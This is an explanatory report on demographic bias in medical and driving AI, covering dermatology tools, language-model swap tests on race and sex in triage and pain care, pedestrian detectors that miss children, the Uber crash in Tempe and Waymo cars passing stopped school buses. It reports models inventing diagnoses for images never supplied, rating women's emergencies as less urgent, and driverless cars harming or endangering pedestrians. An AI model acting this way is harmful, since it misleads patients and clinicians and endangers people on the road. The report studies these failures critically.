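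It will be hard to gather enough evidence on how often DERM misses cancers in Black and Asian patients, because they make up only 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, according to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer. That makes about 43,000 cancers a year, of which roughly 200 would be in Black and Asian patients. Even if DERM assessed all of them, a year's results would measure a 5% miss rate only to within about three percentage points.

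Until then, the extra review is a sensible precaution, but it may protect patients less than it seems to. The dermatologists' results on DDI suggest that a reviewer working from photographs will also miss more cancers on dark skin.

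## Language models that diagnose patients of different race and sex

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often read a patient's race in the patient's notes, whereas chest X-ray models can infer it from an image. Developers train language models to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and then to follow instructions. If that text contains prejudices about patients, a model may learn them.

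Researchers have tested whether language models write stereotyped patient cases, recommend different care for otherwise identical patients, or misdiagnose some groups more often. The evidence is strongest for stereotyped cases. Differences in recommended care are also well documented, but their size and direction vary between models. There is little good evidence so far that stating a patient's race or sex makes current models' diagnoses less accurate.

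### The swap test

Most of these studies use a swap test. A researcher gives a model a case, such as a 45-year-old White man with a broken leg, and asks what to do. The researcher then changes "White man" to "Black woman", leaves every other word alone and asks again. If Y is 1 when the model recommends a strong painkiller and 0 when it doesn't, the effect of changing identity b to identity a is

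Δ = average over cases of [Y(case, a) − Y(case, b)]

Many studies also report the flip rate, the share of cases where the answer changes in either direction. If the answer changes in 20 of 100 cases, ten in favour of women and ten against, the flip rate is 20% but Δ is zero.

A model can answer the same question differently twice, so some flips have nothing to do with the patient. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests. A flip rate is hard to interpret without this background rate.

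The way a researcher signals race can also affect the result. In some of their own tests, Young and Matthews used names instead of stating race, with two names for each group. Google's Gemma 3 rated pain slightly lower for White men than for everyone else, but nearly all the difference came from the name Greg Baker. The model rated the pain of the other White man, Todd Walsh, about the same as that of the other patients. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the test, the result would have looked like a bias against White men.

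A swap test can show that a patient's stated identity changed the answer, but not why. The cause could be the original training text, the later training or the wording of the prompt. Some changes are medically reasonable, since certain diseases are more common in some groups. The test also keeps the symptoms fixed, so it cannot detect a model that misses a disease because its symptoms look different in one group, as the Lyme disease rash does on dark skin.

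### Stereotyped cases

Researchers can also name a disease and ask a model to invent a patient who has it. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Sorich and colleagues (2026) at Flinders University in Australia did this with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Both are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The team generated 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions, specifying that the patients were American, and compared the results with published US figures.

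Both models wrote about Black patients far too often. For the median condition, o3-mini overstated their share by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31. For 14 of the 18 conditions, o3-mini got at least one racial group's share wrong by more than 20 points, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 16. Both models' racial mixes differed significantly from the US figures for every condition after correction for multiple tests. The models also exaggerated sex differences by writing about too many patients of the sex that gets the disease more often.

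The researchers read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 cases. It mentioned that a disease was more prevalent in some group and then picked a patient from that group, without using any figures. This confuses a higher risk with a majority of patients. Suppose a disease is twice as common in Black Americans as in everyone else, and Black people make up 13% of the population. Their share of patients is then

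(0.13 × 2) / (0.13 × 2 + 0.87 × 1) = 23%

so more than three-quarters of patients are not Black.

An earlier study found a median excess of 15 points for GPT-4. Docking and colleagues compared their results with those published figures instead of running GPT-4 again, so it is uncertain whether the reasoning models are worse. Stereotyped cases could mislead medical students or skew another model's training data, but a model that writes them may still diagnose correctly when given a real patient's symptoms.

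*Hearsay* (2026) tested newer models by asking them for a diagnosis from a medical image that was not supplied. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of image type, age, race and sex, though not in every response. Among its invented MRI diagnoses, 77% of those for young women were multiple sclerosis, 98% of those for older women were meningioma (a usually benign tumour), and 69% of those for older men were glioma, another brain tumour. Claude Opus 4.7 invented diagnoses for only six of the combinations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely invented any.

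### Changed recommendations

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a swap test in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients.

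UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health evaluations more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, the only model for which UCSF gives a figure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups at six to seven times the comparison rate, and that the patterns remained after correction for multiple tests.

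This is strong evidence that patients' backgrounds affected those models' answers, though some of the most striking results concern income and LGBTQIA+ identity, not race or sex. Patients could be harmed by too little care, such as a low-income patient missing a needed scan, or by too much, such as a Black patient having an unnecessary procedure.

Sex made a clear difference in some tests of triage, where a model decides how urgently a patient needs care. Young and Matthews (*EQUITRIAGE*, 2026) built 9,346 pairs of cases from real emergency records in Boston, changing the patient's gender and first name between the two versions. Five models rated each case on a five-level urgency scale. The rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other models in between.

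DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent about 2.15 times as often as the man, which could mean longer waits for women if a hospital relied on it. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini-3-Flash and close to even for two other models. The fifth, Nemotron-3-Super, rated the man as less urgent slightly more often, with a ratio of 0.92. Random variation explains little of Gemini's result, because its rating changed in 11.7% of swapped pairs but only 0.4% of identical repeats. Removing the patient's name, age and gender cut the 11.7% to 0.5%.

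Race has also affected triage, at least in older models. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Claude 3 Sonnet gave Black men an average urgency rating of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10, with lower numbers meaning more urgent. OpenAI's o3-mini gave the two groups almost the same averages (2.88 and 2.85).

American doctors have long undertreated pain in Black and Hispanic patients. In their pain study, Young and Matthews found no sign that language models do the same. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations in November 2026 and made 1,386 comparisons between White men and other patients. Only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

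Six differences remained statistically significant under a weaker correction applied within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest gap in treatment was for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning turned on, which offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men. Differences between models were far larger. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93%. The results may not apply to longer medical notes or the strongest models, because the cases were short, the answer format was fixed, and many of the models were small or inexpensive.

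A statistically significant change can also be too small to matter. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Stating the patient's race or sex changed all three models' recommendations, and several effects remained clearly significant after statistical correction. But every average shift on the graded scales was less than 6% of one step, where a step might be the difference between a filling and a root canal. The researchers did not check whether the recommendations were correct, and the models barely agreed with one another on the diagnosis.

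OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and soon reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product on 60 invented scenarios under 16 conditions. Race and sex had no significant effect on its recommendations, although the study was too small to rule out clinically meaningful differences. The product underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, but the researchers could not link this serious failure to either trait. No real patients took part, so the study does not document any injuries.

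### Accuracy on radiology cases

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a patient's race or sex makes a language model's diagnosis less accurate. It used 286 cases with known answers from a quiz in the journal *Radiology*. Each case had eight versions, in which the patient was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and male or female. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version from a written description of the scan and, separately, from the images. With three styles of prompt and three repeats, this produced 123,552 answers.

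The researchers' results do not support their conclusion that the models are biased by race and sex. They counted every comparison with a p-value below 0.05 as a significant difference. Even if race and sex made no difference, about one comparison in 20 would have a p-value that low.

| | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 216 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Sex | 72 | 4 | 3.6 |

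The researchers chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, and acknowledge that this might overestimate the bias. A correction would have left none of the race results significant. Comparing four racial groups takes six tests, so even if the simplest correction is applied to only one set of six, the cut-off falls to 0.05/6, or about 0.008, which is below the study's smallest p-value of 0.02.

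The models could still be biased, even though the number of differences found matches the number expected by chance. The tests overlap because the same answers, such as those for Black women, count in several comparisons. This overlap does not change the expected number of false positives, but it makes the actual number more variable, so a few of the ten differences could be real.

Horiuchi and colleagues also suggest that Black patients may be at a particular disadvantage, because diagnoses were less accurate for them in four of the ten significant race comparisons. But only five of the ten involved Black patients. If a coin toss decided which group had the lower accuracy in each of those five, there would be a 19% chance of it being Black patients in at least four.

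Another suggestion is that asking a model to reason step by step may reduce bias. The step-by-step prompt produced no significant differences, the basic prompt produced ten, and the third style produced four. Chance would predict about five for each. The uneven split may deserve a follow-up, but the researchers did not test whether the gaps were smaller with step-by-step prompting. In *EQUITRIAGE*, step-by-step prompting raised the flip rate for four of the five models.

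GPT-5 was right between 80.5% and 82.3% of the time for every group and prompt when it worked from written descriptions. The confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about four percentage points in any of GPT-5's comparisons by race or sex. The models were much less accurate when they worked from images, but the largest significant gap between racial groups was only 3.5 points.

The quiz cases were online before the developers trained these models. A model that has memorised the answer to a case might give that answer regardless of the patient's race, which could hide a bias that would affect new patients.

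### Whether the training text is to blame

Developers rarely disclose their training text, so researchers have had to use substitutes. Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), built to resemble the training data of Meta's first Llama model. They counted how often words for race appeared within 50 words of the names of 18 diseases.

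Only about 8% of disease mentions had a word for race nearby. Of those words, 46% appeared to refer to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Some of them may have referred to the colour black instead. Writers also often mention a patient's race only if the patient is not White.

These counts poorly predicted the cases that GPT-4 wrote. The text slightly overrepresented Black people in connection with high blood pressure, and GPT-4 overrepresented them far more. The text mentioned Hispanic people too rarely near tuberculosis, but GPT-4 wrote too many Hispanic patients with the disease. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed and suggest that a model may link groups to diseases through intermediate ideas, such as poverty, that a word count would miss.

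A more direct approach is to train models on different text and compare them. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on an 89-billion-token healthcare collection and on two general collections. Models trained on the healthcare text overprescribed opioids for patients described as American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern or North African, and underprescribed them for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text had different patterns. Such a comparison provides better evidence than a swap test does that training text affects how a model treats different patients. However, the patterns also varied with the model's design, and the researchers found them hard to predict.

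## Pedestrian detectors tested on children and dark-skinned people

Many cars that brake or steer themselves rely on a model to detect pedestrians in camera images. Researchers who test such models on stored street photographs have repeatedly found that the models miss children more often than adults. One widely reported study found that they also miss dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people, but this difference largely disappeared when the researchers revised the study.

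### Boxes, scores and misses

A pedestrian detector trains on street images with hand-drawn boxes around the people. For a new image, it outputs its own boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its edges. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict the boxes and scores in a single pass, which is faster but tends to be less accurate. The software then discards every box that scores below a chosen threshold.

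To count misses, researchers compare the remaining boxes with the hand-drawn ones, using a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

A pedestrian usually counts as found if one of the detector's boxes has an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the hand-drawn box, and as missed otherwise. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) treats reducing misses as the main safety goal of training.

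The confidence threshold can greatly change the miss rate. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) that the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians with no threshold, 34% at a threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, the miss rate rose only from 1% to 11%.

The IoU rule also requires a detector to place its box more precisely for a smaller person to count as found. Suppose an adult's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 3,000 pixels and the total area 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the adult counts as found. If a child's box is 24 by 60 pixels, the same 10-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.41, and the child counts as missed.

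In the chest X-ray studies, researchers could compare each group's misses with its false alarms to see whether a badly placed threshold was to blame. They can't do this for pedestrian detectors because, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out, a false alarm is a box with no pedestrian in it, so it doesn't belong to any group.

### Skin tone and loosely drawn boxes

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) appears to have been the first study to test pedestrian detection by skin tone. It used BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco area. Annotators couldn't label skin tone consistently on small figures, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three online workers classified each person in the training images as Fitzpatrick type I to III ("light") or IV to VI ("dark"),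 and the researchers kept a label if two workers agreed. This gave 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. The researchers labelled the test images themselves and identified 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people.

They then tested eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, that other researchers had trained on a general photo collection. Their measure was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. These are the averages for the eight versions:

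| | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose match (IoU of 0.5) | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| Strict match (IoU of 0.75) | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Strict match, unobstructed people only | 74.6 | 62.1 | 12.5 |

The detectors found light-skinned and dark-skinned people about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. An inaccurate box could matter if a car uses it to work out where someone is standing, but this is a very different failure from missing the person entirely. The usual summary of this study, that detectors are worse at detecting dark-skinned pedestrians, does not distinguish between the two failures.

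Wilson and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was that dark-skinned people were partly hidden more often, but the gap remained when they excluded everyone who was obstructed. Another was poor light. With a detector trained on BDD100K, the strict-match gap was 5.5 points by day, but at night the detector did better on dark-skinned people by 11.5 points. The reversal is weak evidence because only 15 dark-skinned people appeared in the night images.

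The third possibility was that training favoured the larger group, so the researchers retrained the detector with extra weight on dark-skinned people. Tripling the weight raised the strict-match score from 53.5 to 58.3 for dark-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for light-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1, and heavier weights did no better.

The researchers acknowledge that the test set was too small. They calculate that a score based on 100 dark-skinned people could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. The gap appeared in every model they tried, but they tested most of the models on the same 100 people.

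### A headline that shrank

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran a much larger test, with eight detectors common in research and 8,311 images from four datasets. These were three datasets from European cities (CityPersons, EuroCity-Day and EuroCity-Night) and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, and a third person settled disagreements. The annotators labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. For skin tone, the team used BDD100K's existing labels.

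In the first version of the paper, the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and children 19.67 points more often than adults. King's College London publicised both figures in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), and outlets such as TNW repeated them (*Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds*, 2023). Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, blamed the gaps on image collections with too few children and dark-skinned people.

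A later version has very different results for skin tone. The table shows miss rates for two of the eight detectors and the average for all eight.

| | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 33.5% | 35.3% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

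The average gap in miss rates is now 20.14 percentage points for age, 1.19 for gender and 0.44 for skin tone. The skin-tone gap is reversed, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often than dark-skinned people.

Both versions include results by weather, which show where the change came from. These are the miss rates when it wasn't raining:

| | Light skin, first version | Dark skin, first version | Light skin, later version | Dark skin, later version |
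|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for nearly 90% of the original gap in these conditions. In the later version, their miss rates for dark-skinned people fell to about a tenth of their original values, while the other six detectors' rates hardly changed. YOLOX's miss rate for adults in dry weather also fell, from 28% to 10%. Li and colleagues do not seem to have explained the revision. They appear to have corrected a mistake in how they ran or scored those two detectors, since new photographs or skin-tone labels should have changed the results for all eight.

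The first version also concluded that one-stage detectors discriminate against dark-skinned people and that developers should consider this when choosing a detector. The one-stage detectors it described were YOLOX and RetinaNet, so that advice lost its basis too. The claim that the gap grows at night also lost its basis. King's College London's release still has the original 7.5% figure.

The gaps behind the later average of 0.44 varied by detector. The four general-purpose detectors, including YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. Three of the four designed for pedestrians missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Only three of the eight gaps were statistically significant, and in all three the detector missed light-skinned people more often.

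Similarly, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a more recent audit of ordinary photographs, found no significant bias by gender, ethnicity or skin tone in how often YOLO11, a newer detector, detected people. There is therefore currently little reason to believe that detectors in general miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones.

Dark skin could still make people harder to detect at a distance on unlit roads, and the existing tests would not reveal it. The skin-tone labels cover only people who take up a large part of the image, and percentages in the later results imply that only 119 of the dark-skinned people were in night scenes. Most pedestrians appear much smaller in camera images. In *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026), 83.2% of the pedestrian boxes from roadside cameras covered less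 than 2,000 pixels, a fifth of the minimum that Wilson and colleagues needed.

### Women at night

During the day, the eight detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women. All eight missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six. The gap tended to widen in low-contrast images.

This is better evidence than anything the study has on skin tone, though the eight results are not independent because every detector processed the same photographs. The cause is unknown. Women's shorter average height is probably not the full explanation, because it would have produced some gap by day as well. Men and women in the night images may also have differed in clothing or in where they were standing. Li and colleagues suggest brightening images and raising their contrast before detection, which might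 improve detection for everyone.

### Too few children or too few pixels

The gap between children and adults is much larger and more consistent. Every detector missed children at a higher rate, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors, missed children five times as often as adults.

Older detectors also missed children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, examined the published results of 33 methods, most of which used hand-designed features. The miss rate was higher for children in 27 of them, including all of the best 24, where it averaged 1.4 times the adult rate. The test images contained only about 40 children, but Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 591 children, which suggests that the gap does not depend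 on one generation of technology.

The obvious explanation for detectors doing worse on children is that datasets contain few of them. Children made up 7% of the people in Brandão's test set and 3% of those in Li and colleagues' images, and *LTV-YOLO* (2026) notes that traditional datasets often lack both age labels and enough young pedestrians. Brandão points out that photographers who work during school hours will find few children on the street. Children also run, crouch and bend down more than adults, so a detector may need more examples of them to do equally well.

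But children are also smaller, and a smaller person occupies fewer pixels. For a simple camera,

height in pixels = f × H / D

where H is the person's height, D is the distance and f is a constant of the camera. If f is 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 20 metres away is 85 pixels tall and a 1-metre child is 50. The child looks as small as an adult 34 metres away. Wu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Self-Mimic Learning for Small-scale Pedestrian Detection*, concluded that classifiers miss small pedestrians mainly because the few available details do not distinguish them well from the background.

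Li and colleagues favour the explanation that detectors miss more children because children take up fewer pixels. They found that children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that the people the detectors missed had smaller boxes than the people they found. These findings suggest that size matters, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains. To measure that, the researchers would have had to compare children and adults whose boxes were equally tall. Any gap that remained would have to come from something about how children look or how rarely they appear in the training data.

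Brandão still found the gap when he used only people who were fairly close and mostly unobstructed, but the children in his images were probably still smaller than the adults, so size may still explain part of it. There is also some evidence that the gap isn't simply due to a shortage of training data. Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, trained a detector on 9.7 million automatically labelled boxes. Its miss rate improved by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people, so adding much more data helped all three groups but did little to narrow the gap. However, they did not add children in particular.

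The two explanations, pedestrian size and the shortage of children in training data, overlap. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN rarely output small boxes, and attributed this to the scarcity of small objects in their training data. Part of the size effect may therefore come from skewed data, which developers could correct by adding more distant pedestrians of any age. Size probably accounts for more of the detection gap between children and adults than the shortage of children does, but nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

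Better cameras would help detectors with children's small size, and more photographs of children would help with their scarcity in the training data, although privacy laws make such photographs hard to collect. The published miss rates may be too low for the situations that matter most, because the annotators skipped anyone under 50 pixels tall. In *Descriptor* (2026), which describes a dataset from thermal cameras, a 1-metre child at a distance relevant to automatic emergency braking is 12 to 23 pixels tall, depending on the camera.

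### Posture, obstructions and wheelchairs

A pedestrian's pose could also affect detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people whose legs were together, whose elbows were straight or who were side-on to the car. These gaps remained when the researchers left out people under 110 pixels tall, so size alone cannot explain them. The side-on gap is the most worrying because approaching drivers usually see people crossing the road from the side.

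Scarcity does not obviously explain all of this. About 75% of the pedestrians in the images had straight elbows, yet they were the ones the detectors missed more often. (Some of the detectors had trained on other images, where the mix may differ.)

Hidden legs raised miss rates more than a hidden head or upper body did. At a threshold of 0.25, ALFNet's miss rate was about 29 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden, while Cascade R-CNN's was about 6 points higher. This is a concern for children because a parked car that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a child.

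Much less is known about disabled pedestrians. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) reported that most training data contained too few of them. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a leading collection of more than 17,000 images, with people in wheelchairs and on crutches, all taken indoors in places such as hospitals. *PMMA* (2026) added over 28,000 images of pedestrians with mobility aids, in nine categories, and used them to test seven detectors.

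In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 photographs to test whether models can tell different kinds of wheelchair apart. An automated taxi might need to do this to pick up a passenger. The models did well on clear images and worse on heavily blurred ones. But no study like Li and colleagues' seems to have compared how often detectors miss wheelchair users and other pedestrians on ordinary streets.

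### From research detectors to cars on the road

All of these figures come from tests on stored images, not from cars on the road. Zhang argued in 2023 that the results still apply to real cars. She told King's College London that car makers do not publish the details of their pedestrian detection but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their detectors have the same problems.

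Zhang's argument that research detectors' errors carry over to the detectors in cars is too confident. Research detectors vary widely. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults, while PRNet missed 45%. In the skin-tone test, CSP missed more than 60% of large, nearby people, and no company could put such a detector in a car. Makers also train on private data, and two detectors with the same design would not make the same errors if their training data differed. The argument is stronger for children than for skin tone, because every detector Zhang's team tested showed the child gap, while the skin-tone gap disappeared in the team's own revision.

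Many self-driving cars also have other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or radar, which uses radio waves. Neither depends on street lighting. Thermal cameras can also help at night. *Domain adaptive pedestrian detection in thermal images* reports a night-time miss rate of 80.56% for a detector using a colour camera and 44.88% for the same design using a thermal camera. But children are smaller targets for lidar too, and Brandão warns that lidar data could have skews of its own. There seem to be very few published tests of lidar detectors by age or skin tone.

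Brandão also notes that a car takes many images of each pedestrian as it approaches, so the detector has more than one chance to find them. The average detector missed 44% of children and 24% of adults in a single image. If each image were an independent chance, it would miss a child in all of five images 1.6% of the time and an adult 0.08% of the time. Both risks are much smaller than for a single image, but the child's risk is about 20 times the adult's, up from about twice. The true risks would be higher because the images are not independent. For example, a child hidden behind a parked car is likely to stay hidden in the next frame.

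Even a perfect detector only detects that someone is there. Some experimental systems use language models to choose the car's next action, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that these models can pick up human drivers' biases about when to give way.

Car makers could settle much of this by publishing miss rates for children and adults, measured with all the car's sensors running and at the distances where it has to start braking. Companies have been reluctant to share any safety data, and *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) examines the barriers to sharing it. Without published miss rates, outsiders have to rely on research detectors and the few crashes that investigators have examined in detail.

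## The Tempe crash and Waymo's passing of school buses

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Since 2025, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children. Both failures happened in uncommon situations, which tend to be scarce in training data. But according to the official records, the main causes were how engineers designed the software and how people supervised it. The records contain almost nothing about the data.

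### Six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with cameras, radar, lidar and its own driving software. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The timeline below combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

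| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The software detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | It repeatedly changed her classification, which at various points was "unknown object" and "bicyclist" |
| 1.5 seconds | She was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her as if she were stationary |
| 1.2 seconds | It determined that a collision was imminent |
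| 0.2 seconds | It alerted the operator |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the collision. At its initial 45 mph, the car would cover more than 100 metres in that time, and hard braking on a dry road would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

Uber's software failed to predict where Herzberg was going. A tracking program estimates a person's speed and direction from their successive positions. Uber's software restarted its tracking whenever its classification of Herzberg changed, losing the earlier positions that would have shown her walking into the car's path. The system's design also "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB, quoted by Rappler.

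*Blind Spot* reports that Uber's engineers had also disabled emergency manoeuvres because these were known to behave erratically. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its normal braking limits, the design did not allow it to brake hard just to lessen the impact. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking as well.

By a rough calculation, if the car was travelling at 40 mph when the software recognised the danger, braking hard immediately (at 7 metres per second squared) would have cut the impact speed to about 10 mph. Braking half a second later would have cut it to about 27 mph.

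The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other factors it cited were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

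### What better training data could have changed

The changing classifications are the software fault most likely to have come from training data. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and a driving dataset may contain few such people, especially at night. This explanation is a guess, because the NTSB did not mention training data in its findings, and poor sensor readings or faulty rules for combining them could also have caused the wrong classifications.

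The other faults were design decisions, and fixing the tracking might have done more than fixing the data. If better data had enabled the software to classify Herzberg correctly from the start, its tracking would not have restarted. That would have helped, but the software still made no allowance for a pedestrian crossing at that point. If the software had kept its record of her movements, it could have predicted that something was about to enter the car's lane even while misclassifying her, and a car should brake for a bicycle or another vehicle too.

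The assumption about crosswalks also matched the road's rules better than the way people used the road. Signs on the median told people not to cross there, but a decorative brick path across it looked like a walkway. Tempe later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch in 24 hours, although a nearby event probably raised the numbers. The northbound lanes carried about 16,800 vehicles a day, so pedestrians were rare compared with cars, but still too common for engineers to ignore.

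Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company had changed many parts of the system by then, so its claim does not show how much any new training data contributed. Investigators attributed her death to an inattentive operator and an unsafe test programme, and nobody has traced it to skewed data.

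### Waymo's first violations

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a mechanical arm. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop sign. Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

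NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably happened before. After hearing about the Atlanta incident, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from its bus cameras and found a series of earlier violations that its bus drivers had not reported, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

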